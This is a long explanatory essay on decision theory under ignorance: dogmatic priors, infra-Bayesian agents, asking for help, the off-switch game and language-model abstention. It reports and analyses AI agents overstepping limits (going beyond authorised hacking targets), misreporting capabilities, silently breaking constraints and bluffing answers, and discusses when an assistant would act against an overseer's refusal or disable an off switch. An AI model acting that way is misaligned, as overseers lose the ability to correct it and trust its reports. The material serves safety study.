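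Suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1 and that this environment has a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95 per cent. While the agent leaves settings alone, this environment makes exactly the same predictions as the rest of the mixture, so no observation can lower its probability. If the agent changed a setting, it would get nothing in this environment and at most 1 in the others, so its expected reward would be at most 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. It therefore leaves every unfamiliar setting alone as long as it expects more than 0.05 from doing so, even if changing one would bring the maximum reward.

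The vacuous credal set couldn't learn because it contained every distribution. The dogmatic agent, by contrast, has a single precise prior, updates it correctly and learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it never learns what would have happened if it had taken the actions it doesn't take. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can settle on a policy that gets a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing.

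A different language makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. Each program in this language begins with an m-bit key, which it uses to scramble the agent's actions before responding to them. All keys are equally likely, so the scrambled actions have the same distribution whatever the agent does. The no-free-lunch result therefore holds even under a prior that should have prevented it.

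Dominance cannot settle the choice of policy either, because no policy dominates another across all computable environments. For any policy, there is a computable environment that gives the maximum reward to an agent that follows it and no reward to one that departs from it at a particular point. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of language.

### Three ways to rescue the prior

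We can't easily dismiss these languages as too peculiar for anyone to choose, because it is hard to say what makes a language peculiar. We might require a language to have short translators to and from some ordinary language. With the numbers above, the dogmatic language needs about five extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the opposite direction, the translator's length depends partly on how complicated the favoured policy is, and "never change an unfamiliar setting" is a simple policy. Leike and Hutter add that such a test still needs a reference language, which somebody has to choose.

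Another response is to make the agent explore. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Thompson sampling can reduce the problem. An agent that uses this method picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current credence in that hypothesis, and acts as if it were true. It will therefore sometimes try actions that look bad under its prior. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent whose average performance converges to the best possible in any computable environment, whatever the language. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap and then behaving as well as possible there. Exploration works best where the agent can undo its mistakes, so it is poorly suited to an agent that might delete something irreplaceable.

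Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to an "information vantage point" instead of searching for a neutral language. The vantage point is everything the learner already has access to, such as installed software, stored files and the web. A predictor counts as simple if a short program can build it from these. They prove that another predictor can do better than this one, beyond a fixed constant, only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

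This is a good answer for prediction, though it means conceding that a useful learner starts from partial information. It doesn't solve the problem of action, because the theorem limits how badly the learner predicts what it sees, and the dogmatic agent already predicts that well.

Real systems may have some preference for simplicity too. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionate share of a wide neural network's possible parameter settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. They say the evidence that modern AI systems approximate a universal preference for short programs is preliminary.

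### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Some programs in AIXI's mixture run for a while and then never produce another symbol. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them. As a result, the probabilities of all possible next symbols can add up to less than 1.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing probability. It is usually treated as a chance of death, meaning that the interaction may end at this point. The designer then has to assign a value to the finished history, and the standard choice is the sum of the rewards so far. The alternative is to treat the missing probability as a failure of the hypothesis, which stops giving predictions although the world continues. The agent is then totally ignorant about what comes next, and the missing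 probability could belong to any continuation. All the ways of distributing it form a credal set. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

An ordinary average needs probabilities that add up to 1. The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, is a kind of average that doesn't. For a reward X that is never negative, it takes the probability of getting at least b, for every level b, and adds these up:

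∫ ν(X ≥ b) db, from b = 0 upwards.

Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 10 and 0.4 to a reward of 4, leaving 0.1 missing. The probability of getting at least b is 0.9 for b up to 4 and 0.5 for b above 4 and up to 10, so the Choquet integral is 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.6. Assigning the missing 0.1 to a reward of 0 gives the same figure. In general, the Choquet integral here equals the lowest expected value in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it follows maxmin expected utility.

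If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the two interpretations give the same value, because dying and receiving 0 forever add the same amount to the total. Otherwise the values can differ. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives the reward. A reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t).

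- Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.
- Always taking action 2 is worth 2 × (1/2 × 1/2) + 2 × (1/4 × 1/4) + … = 2/3.

An agent that treats the missing probability as death therefore prefers action 1. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral for action 2 is higher than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. If 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step. The expected reward at step t is then 1 + 2^(−t), which brings the total to 4/3 and makes action 2 the better choice.

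Planning for the worst case can make an agent bolder, because the worst outcome on its list is not as bad as death. Conversely, when all rewards are negative, an agent that counts death as the end of its losses has a reason to seek it, while one that assumes the worst continuation does not. Wyeth and Hutter suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, and don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism.

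### Infra-Bayesianism

Bayesian agents like AIXI need the true environment, or something very close to it, among their hypotheses. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is an attempt to do without such a model. It allows incomplete hypotheses, such as "this action succeeds at least 40 per cent of the time". Each hypothesis stands for the set of all environments that fit it, and the agent chooses among policies by maxmin expected utility.

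Its method of updating differs from the usual one. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain it for simple problems. Each member of the agent's set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, and it values a plan with payoff f at

λ × (expected value of f under μ) + b.

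When an observation rules out a course of events, a Bayesian agent discards it, but an infra-Bayesian agent adds the utility its plan would have achieved there to the constant term b.

An ordinary maxmin agent would pay to avoid looking at the coin with "safe" and "harmful" painted on its sides, but an infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to avoid looking. It can plan to buy the 40-cent ticket on heads whichever word it sees, for an expected gain of 10 cents under every distribution. Once it has seen "safe", it still counts what the plan would have earned if the coin had shown "harmful". With that included, buying keeps the guaranteed value at 10 cents, while refusing lowers it to a loss of 20 cents, so the agent buys as planned. Critics could object that an agent that cares only about money shouldn't give weight to what it would have earned in a situation that didn't arise. That objection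 resembles Elga's complaint about sticking to a plan for its own sake.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, planning for the worst case is much older than infra-Bayesianism. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) traces it to Matthias Heger's 1994 work on maximising the worst possible return. In 2003, Chris Gaskett found in experiments that this extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Two papers from 2005 took a more moderate approach, in which the agent plans for the worst case only within some margin of error around its model. Aryal and colleagues say that work of this kind typically assumes an environment that doesn't react to the agent's policy, whereas infra-Bayesianism also covers environments containing people or machines that predict what the agent will do.

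### What robustness costs

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on bandits, which are simulated slot machines with several arms. In one test, arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism chooses new probabilities before each pull. In the worst case, the probabilities are 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, so the agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4. It does this even if arm 1 keeps paying more, because the mechanism could be making arm 1 look attractive before lowering its payout.

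The behaviour is sensible if the mechanism might be hostile, but if the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, the agent loses 0.3 per pull forever. The test is also weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism in particular. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would choose arm 2 as well. An agent that had to commit to one arm and wanted to minimise its largest regret would also choose arm 2, because the largest regret is 0.3 per pull for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1.

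In a more informative test, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the arm that gives rewards more often also carries a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is risky. It learns which arm gives rewards more often and then avoids it, because that arm would carry the chance of a large loss if the world were risky.

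The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm with the highest expected payoff. Regret is the expected shortfall in payoff compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
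| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helps the agent with the wrong prior, which still has a catastrophe rate of 64.5 per cent.

When nearly all worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. The figures fit runs of 100 pulls. If the runs were that long, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times and earned less than half of what it could have, but its robustness avoided a catastrophe rate of 1.5 per cent.

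Much of this loss comes from treating partial information as complete ignorance. The figures also fit a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, which gives rewards more often. If q is the probability that the world is risky, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q per pull, which beats the other arm's 0.3 whenever q is below 0.04. An agent with evidence that q was at most 0.03 could have chosen the trapped arm under the same worst-case rule. The agent in the experiment allowed every q from 0 to 1, and a run of ordinary rewards did not rule out the risky world.

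Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box according to its prediction of the agent's choice. The agent made the best choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it was given the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so this didn't test acting under ignorance. All the experiments involve only a handful of hypotheses and no actions that change the agent's later situation.

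### Situations that nobody listed

In these experiments the designers also gave the agent a list of what could go wrong, so it knew that a trap was possible but not whether there was one. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that reinforcement learning as a whole depends on such lists. They use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean roughly what decision theorists call unawareness, and they think the field's basic formalism leaves it out.

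A Markov decision process is a formalism that specifies the possible states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. Researchers usually assume that the agent will work in the same environment it trained in. Robust methods relax this assumption, but the designer still has to specify in advance which quantities may vary and by how much. Meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, also relaxes it, but the designer still has to choose the range of tasks. Lehman and colleagues say that in each case the designer has to anticipate what the agent will face.

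The formalism can also hide slow or distant harm. Training often consists of separate episodes, and nothing that happens after an episode ends affects its score. If an episode finishes when the software agent completes its task, disabling a backup that another team needs next month does not lower the agent's score. Discounting has a similar effect within a long episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a loss 1,000 steps away counts for about one 23,000th of an immediate one.

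Lehman and colleagues illustrate the problem of novelty with mushrooms. A neural network learns to separate edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It is then given an unknown species whose measurements fall within the range of the edible ones. The network will probably classify it as edible, because nothing in the training data indicates otherwise. A sensible forager would leave the mushroom alone, since missing a meal matters much less than dying. Some systems can detect that an input is unlike their training data, but detection doesn't determine the right response. Inaction is not always as safe as it is for the forager, since an agent that leaves an unfamiliar setting unchanged could let a certificate expire.

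As an alternative they point to evolution, which produces varied organisms, and those that can't cope with events die out. Zebra mussels reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and spread rapidly, although nothing had prepared them for those waters in particular. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up the argument and proposes using ordinary optimisation for problems that somebody has already defined and an open-ended search for novelty for the rest.

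Evolution is an awkward model for a single agent, however, because it makes populations robust through a process in which most variants fail. Even trilobites died out, after more than 200 million years. A company might test thousands of varied agents in simulation and keep the survivors, but whoever builds the simulation must still anticipate what belongs in it. Using a diverse set of agents might help more because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, many copies of one policy can all fail at once for the same reason.

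A gap in the formalism also does not necessarily lead to a gap in behaviour. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are useful in many open-ended situations, and that the failures they list, which date from January 2025 or earlier, are likely to change. They attribute the models' success to very broad training data combined with good generalisation. Those data include much human writing about surprises and how people dealt with them, so a model could learn some caution about the unforeseen even though its training objective does not explicitly include it. Lehman and colleagues leave open how far this can go. A fair test would need surprises that were absent from the training data and that the agent's designer had not anticipated.

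## When an artificial agent should ask, wait or decline to act

An agent in an environment it can't model can still ask someone who knows more. Whether it needs probabilities to decide to ask depends on how much is lost by asking and how reliable the answer is. Here are three versions of asking about the unfamiliar setting, where p is again the probability that the change is safe. Changing the setting still yields 10 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't, and leaving it alone yields 0.

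| Version of asking | Safe to change | Harmful to change | Asking is best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, and the answer is always right | 10 | 0 | always |
| Costs 1, and the answer is always right | 9 | −1 | p is between 0.1 and 0.99 |
| Free, but the overseer approves 5% of harmful changes | 10 | −5 | p is above 1/3 |

In the first version, if the setting is safe, asking does as well as changing and better than leaving. If the setting is harmful, asking does as well as leaving and better than changing. Asking therefore dominates both, so an agent should ask whether it has 2,000 records or none.

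Asking no longer dominates if it reduces utility by even 1, because leaving is then better by 1 if the setting is harmful and changing is better by 1 if it is safe. A small error rate also ends the dominance. If the overseer wrongly approves one harmful change in twenty, asking yields −5 on average in the harmful state, and its expected utility is 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5, which is above zero only if p exceeds 1/3.

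In the third version, partial information and complete ignorance lead to different results. An agent whose evidence puts p between 0.4 and 0.9 should ask. For an agent with no evidence, the decision rules conflict: maximin favours leaving, minimax regret favours asking, and the Laplace rule favours asking if the agent lists two possibilities but leaving if it lists eleven. Unawareness is a more serious problem. Even in the first version, where asking is free, asking doesn't dominate if the overseer has never heard of the backup that the change would disable.

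### The value of information

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of the best choice now. If the agent will receive one of several possible pieces of evidence E, the value is

(the sum over E of P(E) × the best expected utility given E) − (the best expected utility now).

An agent that gets a reliable answer makes the change exactly when it is safe, which is worth 10p on average. Without the answer, its best option is worth 0 if p is at most 10/11 and 110p − 100 if p is higher. The answer is therefore worth 10p up to 10/11 and 100(1 − p) beyond that. Its value peaks at about 9.1 when p is 10/11, where changing and leaving have the same expected value. The answer is worth nothing if the agent is already certain.

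At the old thresholds of 0.1 and 0.99, this value equals the penalty for asking, which was 1. The agent can use the same comparison to decide how long to wait for a reply. When p is 0.5, the answer is worth 5, so waiting makes sense as long as the penalty for the delay is less than 5.

According to Good's theorem, free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility with a single prior and is certain to update by conditionalisation. This is because such an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway.

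But an agent that has promised to obey the answer can't ignore it. Suppose p is 0.2 and the overseer approves 5 per cent of harmful changes. An approval raises p to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.04), or about 0.83, which is still below 10/11. An agent that is free to decide will therefore leave the setting alone whatever the overseer says, so the answer neither helps nor harms it. An agent that follows the overseer's verdict has an expected utility of −2.

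### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to a basic problem of AI safety. A machine that pursues a fixed objective usually can't achieve it once it is switched off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. In their model, the robot instead aims to maximise a human's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what the human wants.

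The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and U may be negative. It can act without permission, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational human lets it go ahead if U is at least 0. Compared with the better of the other two moves, waiting then gains the robot the smaller of these two amounts:

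- P(U > 0) × (the average of U when it is positive)
- P(U < 0) × (the average size of U when it is negative)

Neither amount can be negative, so waiting is never worse. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good. With payoffs of 10 and −100, the two amounts are 10p and 100(1 − p). The smaller of them is the value of information calculated above, because the human's decision whether to press the switch tells the robot whether the action is good.

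The result requires a competent human as well as an uncertain robot. A robot that is sure of U will wait only for a human who never makes mistakes. If the robot thinks the human presses the switch at random, it learns nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

To represent human error, they suppose that the human approves the action with probability

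1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more mistakes. With β at 10, the human approves an action worth 10 about 73 per cent of the time, but approves one worth −100 only about once in 22,000. This is a kind assumption, because it makes mistakes common only when little is at stake. A colleague who doesn't know about the backup will approve a disastrous change without hesitation.

### When a helpful agent should not defer

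In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

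| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the user's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, and their average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. So even with a perfectly rational user, an assistant that shares the user's goals exactly acts without the user's permission half the time.

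The problem arises because the assistant has private information. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could make every decision and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But partial remedies, such as giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or opening a limited channel between them, can each make the assistant defer less often under the best joint policy.

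*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions the decision theory behind the result. Good's theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise credences. These agents may pay to avoid evidence, as the maxmin agent did with the painted coin. The theorem also doesn't hold for agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, since they may worry too much about misleading evidence. It can also fail for an agent that doubts its own reasoning. Exact conditionalisation takes too much computation in many realistic problems, so a sensible agent should allow that it may update wrongly. Neth argues that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

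A second problem is that even an ideal Bayesian agent can have reason to act without asking when a person's answers are only slightly unreliable. Suppose an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer is wrong with probability ε in either direction, the expected utility of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε is above about 1.2 per cent.

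Rob still satisfies all the conditions of Good's theorem and would be willing to hear Alice's answer before deciding. But at an ε of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel even if Alice said no, so her refusal would not work as an off switch.

Neth accepts that an agent with a reasonable prior is right to overrule an overseer who is probably mistaken. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want. If deference depends on the agent's prior over what people want, designers have to get that prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

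Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, add that an overseer may look less reliable than she is. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and people have to choose even when they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose between a faster system and one that is easier to audit may pick differently on different days. A machine that assumes she can rank everything will treat this as error, which is a reason not to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want machines to allow for incomplete preferences. They also prove that if the overseer is not fully rational, the machine will stay under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Such uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference on its own.

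Non-Archimedean utilities rank some goals infinitely far above others. If obeying a shutdown instruction has a finite value of 1,000, an agent will disobey when finishing its task is worth more. Giving obedience absolute priority prevents this, and it works well when the agent knows which actions amount to disobedience. When the agent doesn't know, the slightest difference in the chance of disobeying outweighs everything else, so an agent that knows very little about its surroundings could end up unable to do anything useful.

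### Handing over to a mentor

The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* is meant to avoid failures that its designers can't list. It assigns credences to a set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to its actions. At every step it keeps only the most probable models, adding them in order until they cover more than a fraction β of its credence. It then finds the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.

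Suppose the software agent has a credence of 0.96 that the setting is safe and 0.04 that it is harmful. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the safe model and makes the change. With β at 0.97, it considers both models and won't make the change itself. So β determines how improbable a danger must be before the agent disregards it, whereas a maximin agent considers every possibility on its list.

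The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action. To decide, it picks a world-model and a model of the mentor at random according to its credences, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a randomly chosen margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero, the lowest possible reward.

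Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that if some event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it, even if nobody could have described the event in advance.

The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until the event occurs and gives no reward from then on. Before the event, the agent can't tell the two apart by observation. A world like this trapped the dogmatic version of AIXI in a single policy. Here it serves as a safeguard, because an agent with a high enough β always includes the imaginary world among those it considers and so avoids the event. But the agent avoids unprecedented good events in the same way.

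The required β can be extreme. The chance that the safeguard fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the agent's prior probability for the real world and c is the imaginary world's probability as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, the formula guarantees a risk below 1 per cent only if β is above 0.999999.

The real world must also be among the agent's models, and the calculations are intractable unless those models are very simple. The performance results include no time limit, so the agent might need the mentor's help for an extremely long time. The guarantee doesn't cover the mentor's actions, so somebody has to trust the mentor. An agent like this is far from completely ignorant, since it starts with a prior that includes the truth and can call on someone who already behaves safely.

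*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) takes a simpler approach, in which the agent asks a mentor for help unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. This is hard to do over a long run, because the chances of surviving each step multiply. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

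Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain instead. The agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar cases and unpredictably elsewhere, and tries to find out where else it can safely act. If every case is far from the familiar ones, the agent cannot explore safely, and its losses relative to the best policy grow in proportion to time. Caution therefore lets an agent extend its knowledge from familiar cases, but does not give it a safe way to start if it has none.

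### Why language models guess

Nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, as Neth acknowledges. Whether such a model admits ignorance depends heavily on what its developers reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that they mostly reward guessing. (To hallucinate, in this sense, is to state a plausible falsehood with confidence.)

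In one example, researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Somebody with no idea of the date has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so on average a guess scores 1/365 of a point more than admitting ignorance.

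The remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer loses k points and the model's confidence in its answer is c. Answering has an expected score of

c − k(1 − c),

which is above zero only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which is a slip.) The unfamiliar setting follows the same rule: a harmful change loses ten times what a safe one gains, which is where the threshold of 10/11 came from.

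Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions of the main benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. They think separate tests for hallucination will do little good while the main ones still reward bluffing.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a model only to the extent that developers train or select models for high scores on such tests. A penalty helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. A chart in the paper shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

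Part of the problem arises earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at that stage. The result builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample.

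### Noticing a gap and acting on it

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models often detect missing information but carry on anyway. The models did well on complete questions, but abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 per cent of questions that lacked a fact needed for the answer.

The researchers then trained two models to abstain, using ordinary reinforcement learning, and read their reasoning to see whether they had noticed the gap.

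| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after | Noticed the gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

Even after training, each model answered at least 12 per cent of the questions despite having detected that something was missing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly reports that models detect ambiguity in questions but rarely ask about it.

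Gu and colleagues got much better results by training models to decide first whether a question has an answer, and to stop if it doesn't. The trained models abstained almost every time they detected missing information. The reward also favoured shorter reasoning when a model had wrongly answered an incomplete question. This fits the finding in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) that rewarding brevity improves abstention.

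But the scoring still encourages the kind of guessing that Kalai's group criticised. On a complete question, a wrong answer scores 0 and abstaining scores −1, so a model that identifies a question as answerable but lacks the answer scores higher by making one up. The method therefore trains models to detect gaps in the question but does little about gaps in their own knowledge.

Agents that carry out tasks can do more damage than models that only answer questions. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and the information it sees. Each task had a complete version and six others in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

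When goals were unclear, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. Some of that drop reflects good behaviour, because an agent that stopped to ask got no reply and was counted as not finishing. Unclear context mainly made the agents use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an average of 66,600 more per run.

Unclear constraints had the most worrying effect. Completion fell by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the task's restrictions fell by 73 points. The test counted violations of rules the agents had never seen, so they weren't necessarily disobedient. But they finished the work and left no sign that anything was wrong.

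Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions could have helped, by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked something with that system's average result on the complete task. By this estimate, answers could have let the agents finish much of the unfinished work, but would have prevented few of the violations. This fits the difference between partial information and unawareness. An agent without a clear goal can tell that it is missing something, whereas an agent that has never heard of a restriction has no particular reason to ask about it. A general question, such as whether there is anything the agent mustn't touch, might help, but would take some of the user's attention on every task.

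How often the agents asked, and how much they could gain by asking, varied more between harnesses than between models. A developer who wants an agent to ask more may therefore have more success changing the software around the model than changing the model itself.

Newer models may be better at this. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, describes a policy close to asking based on the value of information. The model fills in routine gaps and asks when the answer could change the outcome. While it waits, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions but holds off on consequential decisions. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the model asks when it should, but it reports a test of declining to act, in which models faced a difficult or impossible hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised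 target in 48 per cent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

In another evaluation, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to inaccurately describe what it could do. Accurate reports matter when an overseer needs information that only the agent has, as the user does in the file-deletion game.

Asking is less useful when an agent leaves things out of its reports. Suppose its omissions double the share of harmful changes that the overseer of the unfamiliar setting approves, from 5 per cent to 10. Free asking is then better than leaving the setting alone only if p is above 1/2, instead of 1/3.

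## People's decisions about AI when its effects cannot be foreseen

Nobody has seen how the development of very capable AI turns out, so people deciding what to do about AI cannot ask someone who knows, as a software agent can when it asks a colleague about an unfamiliar setting. They still have to choose whether to fund safety research, slow the technology down or leave it alone.

The strongest current case that people face deep ignorance when making decisions about AI comes from Anthony DiGiovanni, who published it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Many of them count everyone's welfare equally, regardless of when or where a person lives, and many have concluded that work on AI risk is among the best things they can do. DiGiovanni argues that concern for everyone's welfare gives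 them no reason to prefer that work to anything else.

### The unawareness argument

Call a preference between two actions impartial if it rests only on comparing all their consequences, with everybody's welfare counting equally. DiGiovanni's argument has three premises:

- *Normative.* An impartial preference needs more than a feeling that one action looks good. We must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to think through every possible consequence, would give that action the higher expected value.
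- *Conceptual.* If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no grounds for expecting the idealised verdict to be higher, lower or equal. A precise expected value would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which action is better.
- *Empirical.* Our understanding of the total consequences is that coarse for any two actions.

If all three are true, we have no justified impartial preferences. We can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

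DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents an agent's beliefs with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The agent lists the hypotheses it can think of, such as "misaligned AI takes over" (AI with goals its makers didn't intend), and adds a catch-all for the rest. Each hypothesis covers very different futures. The AI might leave humans nothing, or 1 per cent of the reachable universe. One distribution in the set could give these two futures weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another could reverse the weights. If the futures are worth 0 and 10, the hypothesis is worth 2 under the first distribution and 8 under the second. Under the rule called maximality, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution.

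DiGiovanni applies this to research on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems even if they are trying to evade their overseers. The research might lower the chance that rogue AI permanently displaces humans by 2 percentage points, or it might raise that chance by 1 point, for example by making AI companies complacent or drawing people away from more useful work. In DiGiovanni's estimate, it could also lower the chance that benevolent people's values prevail by as much as half a point or raise it by as much as 1 point.

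Suppose a future shaped by benevolent people is worth 100, one shaped by rogue AI is worth 0, and everything else is worth 20. If the research moves 2 percentage points of probability away from rogue AI and splits them equally between the other two outcomes, expected value rises by 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it adds 1 point to rogue AI and takes half a point from each of the others, expected value falls by 0.6. Research could do harm even if it made rogue AI less likely, as intended. If "everything else" is worth −20, moving 2 points there from rogue AI lowers expected value by 0.4.

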